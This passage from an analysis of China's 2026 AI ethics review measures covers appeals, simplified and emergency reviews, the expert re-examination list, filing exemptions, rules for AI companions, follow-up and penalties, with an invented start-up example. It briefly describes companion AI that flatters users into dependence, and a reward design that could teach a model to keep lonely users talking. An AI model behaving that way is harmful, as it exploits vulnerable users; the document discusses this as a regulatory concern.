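If the reviewers ask for changes or refuse a project, they must suggest the changes or give their reasons. An applicant who disagrees has three working days from receiving the decision to appeal. If the grounds for appeal are sufficient, the reviewers must make a new decision within seven working days. The 2023 Measures also allow appeals but set neither deadline. They do require the appeal to be in writing, with reasons and evidence, which is a lot to prepare in three working days if the dispute is about test results.

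The appeal goes to the committee or centre that made the decision, and no rule requires different members to hear it. This works for plain mistakes, such as an overlooked appendix, but less well when the applicant thinks the reviewers were biased or misunderstood the technology, because the reviewers then have to judge their own competence. They also decide whether the grounds for appeal are sufficient, and the seven-day limit does not apply if they find the grounds insufficient. For many applicants, revising the application will be more useful than appealing.

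Only the applicant can appeal. A job seeker who thinks the committee was wrong to approve the ranking program can complain, but cannot make the committee vote again. An institution could improve the process by assigning appeals to an outside expert and committee members who missed the original meeting.

### Mutual recognition between partners

A single sentence in Article 18 allows institutions that run a project together to recognise one another's review results "based on actual circumstances". Ten hospitals testing the same diagnostic program, for example, could avoid holding ten meetings on nearly identical papers. But the article doesn't specify which partner's committee should review the project, so the partners can choose the most lenient one.

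Even a strict review may not be valid elsewhere. In 中国科学报, the medical ethicist Liu Junrong points out that ethics review, unlike a standardised blood test, concerns whether a plan can work safely in a particular place. A leading hospital may be able to control a risk that another hospital cannot. With AI, the second hospital might have older scanners than those that produced the training data, or no radiologist on duty at night to catch the program's errors.

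Liu proposes that the lead hospital hold the full meeting, and that two members at each of the other hospitals then do a simplified review, online or by letter. The other hospitals could directly accept the result for routine observational studies, but not for risky, invasive technologies. AI projects could follow the same pattern, with a local check whenever the equipment, the users or the people affected differ.

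The 2023 Measures let the lead institution set up arrangements for joint review and recognition. Some provinces are going further in medicine. Jiangxi's rules on clinical research, in force since 30 June 2026, support a provincial alliance for mutual recognition under the province's medical ethics expert committee (倪, 2026, *江西12条措施规范临床研究项目伦理审查 6月30日起施行*). Such an alliance could at least agree on a minimum standard for its members.

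Before an international project within the scope of the 2023 Measures starts, it must pass the ethics reviews that each partner's country requires. A Shanghai laboratory working with a German university therefore cannot rely on German approval alone.

### The simplified procedure

Article 19 allows a simplified review in three situations:

- the likelihood and severity of the project's ethical risks are no higher than those of the routine risks of daily life
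- the team wants to make a minor change to an approved plan, and the change does not increase the ratio of risk to benefit
- a follow-up review concerns a project that has had no major changes

The chair designates at least two members to carry out the simplified procedure. They do not have to come from different fields, so two engineers could review a project whose main problem is legal. The reviewers can approve a project but cannot refuse it, because the project moves to the general procedure if they reach a negative opinion, have doubts or disagree. The 2023 Measures also require the decision to explain why the simplified procedure was suitable, so a later inspector can check the reasons.

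The comparison with daily life comes from research on people. The 2023 Measures define minimal risk as the routine risk of daily life or of a health check-up. A committee can compare taking a blood sample with a check-up fairly easily, but will find it much harder to name an everyday equivalent for a program that writes persuasive political messages.

It is also unclear whose daily life counts. A delivery rider in heavy traffic faces more danger than an office worker, but that is a poor reason to review the rider's scheduling software less carefully. As AI spreads, more of its risks become part of daily life, so a company could argue that its new recommendation system is no riskier than the five already on people's phones, even if those five do harm.

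Small risks also add up across many users. Suppose an app gives each user a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm in a year. That is lower than many everyday risks, but an app with 20 million users would seriously harm about 200 people a year. Article 19 does not specify whether reviewers should consider the risk to one person or to all users together. A cautious committee would consider both, and hold a full meeting if it could not name the everyday risk it was using for comparison.

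The rule on minor changes has a gap too. Under the 2023 Measures, a change can avoid a full meeting only if it doesn't affect the balance of risk and benefit, so even a safer design might need one. The 2026 wording sensibly lets safer designs skip the meeting. But if a change doubles both the risk and the benefit, the ratio stays the same, and whether the change needs a full meeting depends on whether the committee considers it "minor". For changes to approved trials, the Beijing hospital asks for the old text, the new text and the reason for each change, plus a declaration that nothing else is different. This lets two reviewers quickly see whether a supposedly minor change needs a full meeting.

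### The emergency procedure

Article 27 requires committees and service centres to prepare a procedure for public emergencies and other urgent situations. A university might use this procedure when adapting a model that predicts where an epidemic will spread, or a company when adapting software that directs rescue teams after an earthquake. Commercial pressure, such as a competitor's product launch, would probably not qualify.

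The reviewers should generally finish within 72 hours. If the project also needs an expert re-examination, they should generally finish their own part within 36 hours. The 2023 Measures count the re-examination towards the 72 hours, which would leave the outside experts the other 36.

The emergency articles set no separate quorum. Article 28 requires reviewers to maintain quality and strengthen follow-up, and lets them invite advisers when necessary. The 2023 Measures are stricter about expertise. Members from the relevant fields must take part, and if the committee has none, it must invite outside experts. The 2023 Measures also forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

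In three days, a committee can read a plan and question the team, but it can seldom repeat the team's tests. It could therefore approve the work for only two weeks and hold a full meeting before the approval expires. Otherwise, a tracking system built for an epidemic could stay in use for years after only a hurried review.

### Self-regulation or a state permit

Geopolitechs describes the whole process as "quasi-administrative approval" and compares it to the regulation of medicines. 周维佳 and colleagues, writing about the 2023 Measures, place more emphasis on each institution's responsibility for its own reviews. Whether companies are regulating themselves or applying for something close to a state permit depends largely on the project.

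For a start-up without a committee, the process works much like a permit, because the company cannot begin a risky project until a state-supervised service centre approves it. For projects on the re-examination list, the authorities convene the experts, and the committee must base its final decision on their opinion. Even a company with its own committee has to follow the state's criteria, deadlines and voting rule. Article 26 can waive the re-examination if a filing or administrative approval already covers ethics, which suggests that the ministries see re-examination and these other procedures as partly interchangeable.

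One argument for treating the review as self-regulation is that, for most projects at large companies, no official reads the application or can refuse it beforehand. The company appoints and pays for the committee that decides, and the same committee hears any appeal. The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress likewise makes institutions responsible for reviewing their own research. China's Administrative Licensing Law also bars ministries from creating a permit through a normative document, so the ten bodies would have had no power to introduce the review in this form if it were legally a permit.

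The legal argument about the review's formal status is persuasive, but the process is still not voluntary. "Compulsory self-regulation" fairly describes the review of the job-ranking program, since the state dictates the procedure and the company makes the decision. A companion robot on the re-examination list needs something much closer to a permit, because its developer cannot realistically go ahead if the outside experts object.

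The distinction also affects who is to blame for a bad approval. A company that regulates itself can hardly defend a harmful product by saying that its own committee approved it. If a provincial panel also endorsed the project, the province has a reason to defend the decision and may be slower to admit a mistake.

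## Expert re-examination of three kinds of AI development

A committee's approval is normally enough for a project to start. For projects on the re-examination list, that approval is only an initial opinion, and a province or ministry must convene outside experts to check it. The annex to the 2026 Measures describes each of the three kinds of listed development in one sentence, without definitions or examples, so committees have to work out for themselves which projects belong on the list.

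### What the three entries cover

One entry covers "human-machine fusion" systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health. The clearest examples are devices that work almost as part of the body, such as a powered leg brace that learns how a stroke patient walks, or a headband that reads brain signals and plays sounds to calm the wearer. A chatbot on a phone is harder to classify, because talking to a program is not obviously fusion. 段 and colleagues think that human-like AI very likely falls on the list, and that a companion robot may come directly under this entry because it affects emotions. Xinhua's report on the pilot programme names emotional dependence as a growing risk. The developer of a companion chatbot should therefore expect a re-examination, even though a strict reading of "fusion" might exempt it.

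The annex does not specify how strong an effect must be. A committee could ask whether the system is likely to change how people sleep, spend money or treat their families. A navigation app changes behaviour too, but few people would call its influence strong.

Another entry covers algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and steer social consciousness. The recommendation system of a video platform with 100 million users is a clear case. Duan and colleagues suggest AI opinion leaders and virtual presenters used on a large scale as examples. A general chatbot probably also qualifies if many people ask it about politics or history.

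Translators disagree about whether a system needs both abilities. CSET and *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) use "or", but the Chinese text joins the two with *he* ("and"), and MIIT's explanation repeats the phrase. Read literally, the Chinese would exclude an app that helps neighbours organise a protest but has no influence on what they believe. A committee is unlikely to risk excluding such an app, since the two abilities are hard to separate in practice.

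The remaining entry covers highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. Examples might be a driverless taxi or an insulin pump that sets its own doses. Whether a system is covered depends heavily on how autonomous it is. The science ministry's guide to research on AI in medical imaging describes such AI as mainly assisting doctors, so a program that marks possible tumours for a radiologist probably stays off the list, though this is less clear if a tired radiologist accepts every suggestion. A program that sends patients home before any doctor has seen their scans probably belongs on it.

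The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the entry might also cover software that defends a power station's network without waiting for an operator. It would not cover the job-ranking program, which puts nobody in physical danger.

SESEC describes the list as a trigger for more review rather than a formal risk classification like the EU's. Reviewers apply the same six criteria to listed projects as to any others.

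### The same entries in the 2023 list

The 2026 list is less new than press reports suggest. The 2023 Measures, which 周维佳 and colleagues credit with introducing expert re-examination, already listed seven kinds of research that required it. In CSET's translation, the last three are almost identical to the three in the 2026 annex. Developers of these systems have therefore needed expert re-examination since December 2023.

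The other four kinds of research come from biology and medicine:

- creating new species that could significantly affect health, values or the environment
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos and growing them into animals
- basic research that changes the genetic material of human germ cells or early embryos
- clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness

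An AI-controlled brain implant for depression could be on both lists, as a brain-computer interface and as a fusion system. The measures do not specify whether it needs two re-examinations. Using one panel with the right experts would be sensible.

The ministries had more than two years to update the AI entries and left them almost unchanged. The list still has no entry for base models as such, for agents that can run commands on a computer, or for models that could help someone make a weapon. It covers a laboratory's most capable model mainly because that model can influence public opinion. A model that is excellent at finding security flaws but has only a few engineers as users might not be covered.

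Article 21 lets MIIT and MOST change the AI list with other departments as needed, whereas MOST publishes the 2023 list. If the ministries removed an entry from only the AI list, lawyers could argue about whether the corresponding entry in the 2023 list still applied.

### Public order and Party order

MIIT's explanation repeats the entry on public opinion without comment. The 2023 Measures give the official reason for the list, which is reserved for new activities that may create significant ethical risks. On this reading, a system that reaches millions of people needs a second check because its errors and fabrications can do unusually wide damage. CSET instead emphasises protecting Party-led order.

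The wording partly supports CSET's reading. The entry covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of whether they deceive or harm anyone. An app that truthfully reports a polluted river and helps residents organise is covered, and so is one that spreads rumours. The Chinese verb for "steer", *yindao*, is also the Party's usual term for its own guidance of public opinion through the media.

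None of the six review criteria mentions political loyalty. The entry makes no exception for state media, so an official newspaper that develops its own recommendation algorithm would need the same re-examination as a private platform.

The two readings are compatible. The experts must check that the initial opinion complies with Chinese law and national rules, which contain many political limits on content. A panel can therefore enforce those limits as part of its legal check and also worry about deepfakes and panic, as regulators elsewhere do.

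### From the initial opinion to the final decision

Once a project has passed the initial review, the institution applies for the re-examination under Article 22. If several institutions are collaborating, the lead institution applies. State-owned companies directly under the central government apply to the relevant ministry, as do universities, institutes and hospitals that belong directly to central bodies. Everyone else applies to the department their province has put in charge of AI ethics. Peking University would apply to a ministry, and a private company in Hangzhou would apply to the department in Zhejiang province.

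Only approvals go to the experts. If a committee wrongly refuses a useful project, re-examination offers no way to correct the mistake.

The institution submits the original application papers, the initial opinion and anything else the organisers request. Under the 2023 Measures, the province or ministry forms a panel of at least five people, made up of leading specialists in the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Panel members may not re-examine a project that their own committee reviewed. They must declare any direct interest, step aside where the rules require it and keep what they learn confidential.

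The panel mainly judges whether the initial opinion complies with the law and with ethics requirements, and whether it assesses the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably. On the second point, the experts must also consider the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science. That instruction could favour leniency, for example if a company argues that it must catch up with a foreign competitor.

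The panel can question the committee and the researchers, but no rule requires it to test the system. It mostly reviews the committee's judgement from documents, so it is likely to notice if a safety test is missing but may not notice if a test was done badly.

The experts can only approve or disapprove, and two-thirds of the whole panel must support the opinion, so a panel of five needs four votes. An absent expert therefore has the same effect as a vote against, whereas an ethics committee counts only the members present. Because the panel cannot formally ask for changes, a small defect can lead to a refusal unless the institution corrects it before the vote.

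Article 23 requires an answer within 30 calendar days of the day the province or ministry receives the application. The 2023 Measures required an answer "generally" within 30 days, and the 2026 text drops that word. It also provides for no extension, unlike the rule for the first review. But it sets no consequence for a late answer, so an institution can do little except wait if the panel misses the deadline.

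Under Article 24, the committee or service centre then makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion. It probably could not approve a project that the panel had rejected, but it might still refuse one that the panel had approved, perhaps because of new evidence. Article 24 sets no deadline for this step, although the step may require only a signature.

An institution whose project fails expert re-examination can appeal to the committee, but the committee cannot change the experts' opinion, and the measures provide no appeal against the panel. The practical course is to revise the project and apply again.

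### What companies file with the internet regulator

Article 26 can exempt a project from re-examination if other rules already cover ethics. Estimating how many projects this affects requires knowing what companies file with the CAC and when.

Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city government guide for companies, distinguishes three procedures. One is algorithm filing, which the 2022 rules require of services with public influence. The company submits its details and then information about the algorithm through a national website within ten working days of launching the service. 解 and colleagues point out that the deep synthesis rules also require filing by firms that only supply the technology.

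Large-model filing applies to generative AI services with the same kind of influence, and it works much more like a permit. The company tests its model and gives the provincial internet office its documents and test accounts. The office checks both and, if satisfied, passes the case to the CAC for another check of the documents and the technology. A company that fails has to change its documents or its model and apply again.

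Registration is a lighter procedure for companies that build a service directly on somebody else's filed model, for instance by renting access over the internet. They do not have to submit a safety assessment report.

All three concern services to the public. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

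### How much the Article 26 exemption removes

Under Article 26, a project may skip the re-examination if rules on matters such as deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services require it to go through registration, filing or administrative approval, and if those rules make compliance with ethics requirements a "condition for approval" and "regulatory content".

The 2023 Measures have a similar exemption, but it names only administrative approval "and other" regulatory measures. The 2026 version also names registration and filing. MIIT's explanation presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

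The second condition is ambiguous because the Chinese text in *清风物语* separates "condition for approval" from "regulatory content" with a *dunhao*, a list comma that can mean "and" or "or". Geopolitechs translates it as "or", while CSET's translation of the 2025 draft uses "and".

If the mark means "or", the exemption is very wide. The rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis require companies to have an ethics review system, so ethics is part of their regulatory content. These rules use nearly the same test of public influence as the re-examination list, so they would exempt most public chatbots and recommendation systems. The entry on public opinion would then not apply to the systems that seem to fit it best.

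If the mark means "and", the exemption may cover almost nothing. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (2025), 刘田龙 reports that lawyers disagree about the legal nature of algorithm filing, and argues for treating it as a factual act instead of a legal decision. On that view, filing involves no approval that could depend on ethics. Large-model filing does involve a decision, but the Guangzhou guide does not mention ethics among what officials check.

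段 and colleagues take a middle position. In their example, a company that has completed its safety assessment and algorithm filing for a companion service might not need a separate re-examination if the filing process already made ethics a condition for approval. They do not claim that any existing filing process does this.

The history of the text favours a fairly broad reading, because the drafters would have had little reason to mention filing if no filing could qualify. But they also added the condition about ethics, which would be pointless if every filing qualified. The ministries could settle the question by publishing a list of the filings that qualify.

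The exemption also raises a timing problem, because a company needs an ethics decision on a new chatbot before development starts but files months later, when it has something to launch. If the exemption requires a completed filing, as in the lawyers' example, it mainly helps with later versions of an existing service. If it also covers services that will have to be filed once finished, a new project can skip the experts immediately, but then nobody outside the committee or service centre checks the ethics before the company builds the system.

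Filing may also be a poor substitute for a panel of experts. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), a study of filing for generative AI, finds that the authorities do not fully perform their filing duties. It recommends giving them clear duties to accept papers and check procedure. An official who checks that the papers are complete does not assess whether lonely users will become dependent, as a psychologist might.

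Even on the broadest reading of the exemption, some of the listed kinds of AI development would still need expert re-examination. A persuasion model that a university builds only for experiments never becomes a public service, so the university has nothing to file. Driverless vehicles and surgical robots fall outside the three fields that Article 26 names, although the list in the Chinese text ends with the open-ended *deng* ("etc."). A maker of surgical robots could so argue that medical device approval, which relies on clinical trials with their own ethics reviews, is an equivalent form of regulation.

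The exemption waives only the re-examination. The project still needs its first review and, because it remains on the list, a follow-up review about every six months.

### Whether filing requires proof of ethics review

Article 26 is the only article that mentions the filing of algorithms and AI services, and under it a filing may exempt a company from one stage of the ethics review. Geopolitechs writes in the introduction to its translation that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the 37 articles it translates contains this requirement.

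The Guangzhou guide does not support the claim either, since neither of its lists of filing documents contains an ethics approval. For algorithm filing, it lists a letter of commitment, a description of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm safety, a safety self-assessment and the information for publication. The main documents for large-model filing include a safety assessment, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.

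The guide seems to date from early 2025, however, so it cannot show what officials have asked for since the 2026 Measures appeared. An official could reasonably ask to see an ethics decision, because the rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to have a system of ethics review. A company would therefore be wise to have its decision ready when it files, but the 2026 Measures do not require it to submit one.

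### The rules on human-like interactive services

The newest filing duty matters most for AI companions. The CAC released draft rules on human-like interactive services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The CAC and four other departments, including MIIT, issued the final version on 10 April, about a week after MIIT published the ethics measures. The rules have been in force since 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*).

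They apply to public services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples. Customer service, work assistants and teaching programs are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

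City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation of China's interim measures on humanlike interactive AI services, shows how closely those rules overlap with an ethics review. A provider may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or make replacing human contact or encouraging addiction a goal of the service. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave without trying to keep them talking. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companions.

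Article 9 of the rules requires each provider to set up an ethics review system, and Article 26 requires algorithm filing, which the internet authorities check every year. A provider must also carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet office when it launches a service, adds human-like functions or reaches certain numbers of users. App stores must check the assessment and the filing, so a company that skips them may be unable to distribute its app.

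The list of points for the safety assessment includes training data, the handling of users in crisis, time spent on the service, and protection for minors and the elderly, but not the ethics review. The rules make ethics part of their regulatory content but do not clearly make it a condition for filing. Whether an AI companion qualifies for the exemption therefore depends on how the ambiguous *dunhao* (the Chinese enumeration comma) is read.

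Another risk is that each authority relies on the other. The CAC may assume that the company's ethics review has dealt with dependence, and the province may skip the re-examination because the CAC's rules cover ethics.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), 董慧娟 and 汪彬 criticise the CAC's rules for unclear concepts and for leaving the regulated companies' position uncertain. They propose assessing risks in advance and giving direct and indirect providers separate duties. Separate duties would help when one company publishes a model and another turns it into a companion.

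### An invented example: from application to first follow-up

Lamplight, a hypothetical start-up with 12 employees, wants to turn an open-weight language model into a voice companion for adults who live alone. It plans to fine-tune the model on conversations written by actors. It has no ethics committee, so it applies to a service centre, which accepts the application on 1 March 2027.

The centre decides that the companion belongs on the re-examination list because of its likely effect on users' emotions. It also notices that Lamplight plans to reward the model for long conversations. That could teach the model to keep lonely people talking, so Lamplight agrees during the review to reward it for helpful answers instead. The centre gives its initial approval on 31 March, the last day of the 30-day limit.

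Lamplight applies to the province on 6 April. The province cannot entrust the re-examination to the same centre, so it forms a panel of two language-model researchers, a clinical psychologist, an ethicist and a lawyer. The psychologist asks what the companion will do if a user talks about suicide. Under Lamplight's plan it would only show a telephone number, but the company can add a trained person to take over such conversations. Doing so before the vote may win the project the four votes it needs. If the psychologist and the ethicist still vote against it, the project fails with only three votes in favour.

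The panel approves on 6 May, again on the last permitted day. The centre has no deadline for its final decision, and in this example it takes a week. Lamplight can start work on 13 May, 73 days after the centre accepted its application, and the first follow-up review is due by 13 November. The table compares this calendar with two alternatives.

| Step | Re-examination | Exemption applies | Not on the list |
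|---|---|---|---|
| Centre accepts the application | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Centre completes the first review | 31 March | 31 March | 31 March |
| Lamplight applies to the province | 6 April | – | – |
| Experts give their opinion | 6 May | – | – |
| Final decision | 13 May (no fixed limit) | 31 March | 31 March |
| First follow-up due by | 13 November 2027 | 30 September 2027 | 31 March 2028 |

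With the exemption, Lamplight could start 43 days earlier, but an outside psychologist might never have asked about suicidal users. The CAC's rules would still require Lamplight to intervene when a user is clearly in danger and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. So the experts might have found a problem the company had to solve anyway, but they would have found it before Lamplight built the system.

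It is doubtful that Lamplight can claim the exemption in March 2027. The CAC's rules on human-like services are in force, so the finished companion will need an algorithm filing and a safety assessment. Because Lamplight runs its own altered version of the model, it will probably also need a full large-model filing, not just registration. But in March it will have no service to file. If the exemption depends on a completed filing, the company needs the re-examination for its first version and may avoid it only for later ones.

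The measures do not specify who decides whether the exemption applies. The centre has to classify the project, but the province runs the re-examination and could later object that Lamplight had skipped it. Lamplight should ask the province for a written answer before relying on the exemption. Waiting a few weeks for one would use up much of the 43 days the company hoped to save.

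## After approval: follow-up, registration and penalties

After approval, the work is subject to yearly or six-monthly follow-up reviews. Article 17 also requires the project head to identify changes in the ethical risks promptly and report them to the committee or service centre. Either body can suspend or end the work if necessary.

### What a follow-up review covers

The 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, list what reviewers should check, including how the team has carried out or adjusted its plan, whether it has put its safeguards into practice, and whether the risks may have changed. Reviewers can also require documents from the project head. For the job-ranking program, they could ask for the monthly figures on women's share of the shortlists and a record of what the responsible manager did each time the gap exceeded the limit.

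Two members can do a follow-up under the simplified procedure if the project has had no major adjustments. They usually learn of adjustments from the project head, so a team that conceals a major adjustment may get the lightest check.

Neither set of measures specifies when follow-up ends. The better view is that it lasts as long as the team keeps changing the system. The rules cover research and development, and companies usually keep developing an AI product after its launch by training and adjusting it. Follow-up would then stop once the company no longer changes the product, even if it still sells the product and customers discover a new harm. A company could instead argue that follow-up ends when the product goes on sale, because research and development is over by then.

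The power to suspend work has limits too. Article 17 does not mention recalling a product, and nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If a team ignores a suspension, the company's own committee can take the matter to the chief executive. A service centre has no authority inside the company, so it would probably have to turn to the provincial authorities. Neither set of measures expressly requires reviewers to report a suspension to the authorities immediately.

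### Models that change every few weeks

Yearly checks suit AI less well than drug trials, in which the drug and the dose may stay the same for years. A developer that updates its model every three weeks will release about 17 versions between two annual reviews. If one update makes the model more dangerous and nobody reports it, reviewers will have to wait six months on average for their first chance to notice, assuming the update is equally likely to come at any point between reviews. By then the developer will have released about eight more versions. Reviews every six months would cut the average delay to three months, or about four versions.

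Much shorter intervals would be hard to manage. If a committee with 20 approved projects checked each one monthly, it would carry out 240 reviews a year and find nothing in most of them. The duty to report changes therefore matters more than the scheduled reviews, but it depends on a project head who may have to report something that could get the project suspended. A committee can make the duty harder to evade by requiring the team to run the same tests on every new version and submit the results, whether or not the team thinks the risk has changed. The intervals are upper limits, so the committee can call an extra review whenever the results get worse.

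### What counts as a significant change

If the ethical risks of a listed project change significantly, Article 25 requires a new ethics review and a new expert re-examination. The 2026 measures do not define "significant", and a question-and-answer article in China Electronics News repeats the rule without explaining the word. For other projects, under the 2023 Measures, the committee must weigh risk and benefit again, suggest whether to continue or suspend the work, and hold a new review if necessary.

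In the Chinese text published by the 中国科学院物理研究所 (Institute of Physics), Article 25 refers to a change in the risk, not in the software. A change may therefore count if teenagers start using a program meant for adults, even though the model is the same, but rewriting half the code does not count if the risks stay the same. The 2023 Measures support this reading, because they list changes in the external environment as a possible cause. Read literally, Article 25 also covers a large fall in risk, but sending a safer product back to the experts would serve little purpose.

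The CAC's rules on human-like services have more concrete triggers for reassessment. As 段 and colleagues note, a provider must repeat its safety assessment after a major technical change and when it reaches certain numbers of users. A committee could use both triggers. The table applies them to Lamplight, the invented start-up with a voice companion for adults who live alone.

| Change | Significant change in risk? |
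|---|---|
| Faster servers, same model | No |
| New base model, same purpose | Unknown until Lamplight repeats its original safety tests |
| The companion remembers every past conversation | Probably, because attachment may deepen and a leak would expose more |
| Lamplight advertises to 16-year-olds | Yes |
| No change to the software, but average use rises from 30 minutes to four hours a day | Yes |

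Lamplight's first approval took 73 days, and the company produces an update every three weeks. If every update needed the same process, Lamplight would have three more ready before it got an answer on the first. The committee or centre could avoid this by approving a range of changes in advance. Lamplight could then release any version whose safety test results stayed within fixed limits, and would need a new review only for a version outside them. This works only if the tests measure the right things, so the reviewers should also look at complaints and records of real use.

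### Registration and annual reports

Article 30 requires institutions to register on a national platform for science and technology ethics, for which MOST is responsible. The deadlines and contents come from the 2023 Measures:

- within 30 days of setting up a committee, its members, charter and working rules
- within 30 days of the approval of a listed project, its plan and the results of the review and re-examination
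- by 31 March each year, a report on the committee's work in the previous year and another on the progress of listed projects

Institutions must keep the registered details up to date. Service centres also register and report each year. If Lamplight gets its final approval on 13 May 2027, it must register the companion by 12 June and submit its first progress report by 31 March 2028.

Projects off the list need no individual registration, so the authorities may know nothing about the job-ranking program except what the company's committee chooses to include in its annual report. Neither set of measures specifies what that report must contain. Including the numbers of applications, refusals and suspensions would help, since a committee that approves all of its 200 applications may need closer scrutiny. Because the report is annual, the authorities might not read about an incident in early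 January 2027 until the end of March 2028, almost 15 months later.

### Supervisors and complaints

Because MOST is responsible for the platform but MIIT leads on AI, Article 30 requires MOST and the other departments to share the registration data. The ministries handle everyday supervision in their own industries, and the provinces do so in their own territory.

Each provincial government decides which of its departments handles AI ethics, so a company may deal with the industry department in one province and the science department in another. Under Article 34, provinces and ministries "may" write more detailed rules, whereas CSET's translation of the 2025 draft has "shall". According to Xinhua, the pilot programme's tasks also include refining provincial arrangements.

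These responsibilities overlap. A private hospital in Hangzhou that trains a diagnostic model answers to Zhejiang's AI ethics department because of its location and to the health authorities because of its industry, while the CAC oversees its use of personal information. Under the 2023 Measures, if the state funds the project, the body that manages the funding organises the investigation of any breach. Provinces and ministries handle other major cases according to their duties, but the Measures do not specify who leads when a case falls under more than one of them.

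Article 31 requires provinces, ministries and institutions to keep channels open for reporting violations. Anyone can complain, including a rejected job applicant or an engineer who knows a colleague hid a failed test. But neither set of measures imposes a deadline for handling complaints, requires a reply or protects complainants.

Complainants have stronger rights under other laws. Article 65 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires authorities that receive a complaint about personal information to tell the complainant the result. The Cybersecurity Law requires authorities to keep secret the identity of anyone who reports a threat to network security and to protect that person's rights. An engineer who has found both an ethics breach and a data breach would therefore be wise to report the data breach to the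 internet authorities as well.

### Four laws with penalties

Because the 2026 Measures cannot create penalties, Article 32 relies on penalties in four named laws and other relevant rules. The draft named only the Scientific and Technological Progress Law. Naming three more does not extend those laws, though it makes the threat look larger. An authority can fine a company under one of them only if the company has broken a provision for which that law sets a fine.

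The Scientific and Technological Progress Law fits best, because it requires institutions to carry out ethics reviews (*Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress*, official English translation, China Daily, 2021). Under Article 112, the authorities can order an institution to correct research that violates ethics, and can recover state funding and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they publicise the violation and bar the institution from state-funded research for a time. Article 113 sets similar sanctions for breaking the rules on managing research, including a warning or public reprimand. These measures can badly hurt a university, but the loss of state grants doesn't affect a company that pays for its own research.

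The Personal Information Protection Law has the largest fines, but they are for misusing data. If the job-ranking company skips both the impact assessment that the law requires and the ethics review, only the missing assessment exposes it to these fines. The law also requires a company to pay compensation if its use of personal information causes harm, unless it can prove that it was not at fault. A careful record of an ethics review might help it prove this.

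The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires in Article 28 that data processing and research on new data technologies conform to social morals and ethics. This is the law's closest provision to an ethics review, but it has no fine attached. The fines in Article 45 are for breaches of Articles 27, 29 and 30, which concern security management, incidents and risk assessments.

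The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar gap. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms for AI and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The article imposes no duty on companies, and the law's chapter on penalties does not mention it. The amendment did raise the fines for poor network security. The maximum for ordinary network operators was previously 100,000 yuan, according to Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress (*China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, 2026).

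| Law | What it can punish in an AI project | Largest fines for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and Technological Progress Law | Unethical research, breaches of research rules, faked results | No amounts stated |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Unlawful use of personal information, including a missing impact assessment | 1 million yuan for refusing to correct a breach; 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases |
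| Data Security Law | Poor data security, illegal export of important data | 2 million yuan for a massive leak; 10 million yuan for serious export cases or endangering the state's core data |
| Cybersecurity Law | Poor network security, failure to stop banned content | 2 million yuan for a large leak; 10 million yuan for exceptionally severe consequences |

### Breaches that fall between the laws

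The 2023 Measures add a list of breaches, including starting without approval, going beyond the approved plan, obtaining approval by fraud and obstructing a review, but they too refer to other laws for the punishment. An authority can still cite the list to show that a company has broken the rules on managing research and so falls under Article 113 of the Scientific and Technological Progress Law.

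If the job-ranking company uses its own money, completes the impact assessment and keeps its data secure but never applies for an ethics review, the authorities can order it to correct the breach and can warn or publicly reprimand it. They might try to use the harsher Article 112, but would have to argue that skipping the review violates research ethics even if the program is harmless. The same limits apply to a company that fails to set up a required committee, conceals a new risk or never submits an annual report.

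Honest applicants may even seem worse off than companies that do not apply. If Lamplight had started without applying, it would have saved 73 days and risked mainly a reprimand. A team that fakes safety results for its application could be fined under the Scientific and Technological Progress Law for falsifying research results. That fine would not apply to a team that submits nothing, because it has not falsified any results.

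A reprimand may still matter to a company that needs the government's goodwill. Companion services need an algorithm filing, and public bodies may avoid a supplier that the authorities have criticised. Under Article 112, a serious offender can also lose the right to apply for permits for related research. These pressures are much weaker on a small team that publishes a model and then disappears.

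It is unclear whether any authority has yet punished anyone under Article 32. Outsiders might not recognise such a case, because a fine for misusing applicants' data would count as a data protection case even if the company had also skipped its ethics review. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reported that in August 2026 MIIT's vice minister Xin Guobin said several cities were still being organised to put the reviews into practice. That suggests the ministry was concentrating on building the system before punishing those who ignored it.

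### What a national AI law could change

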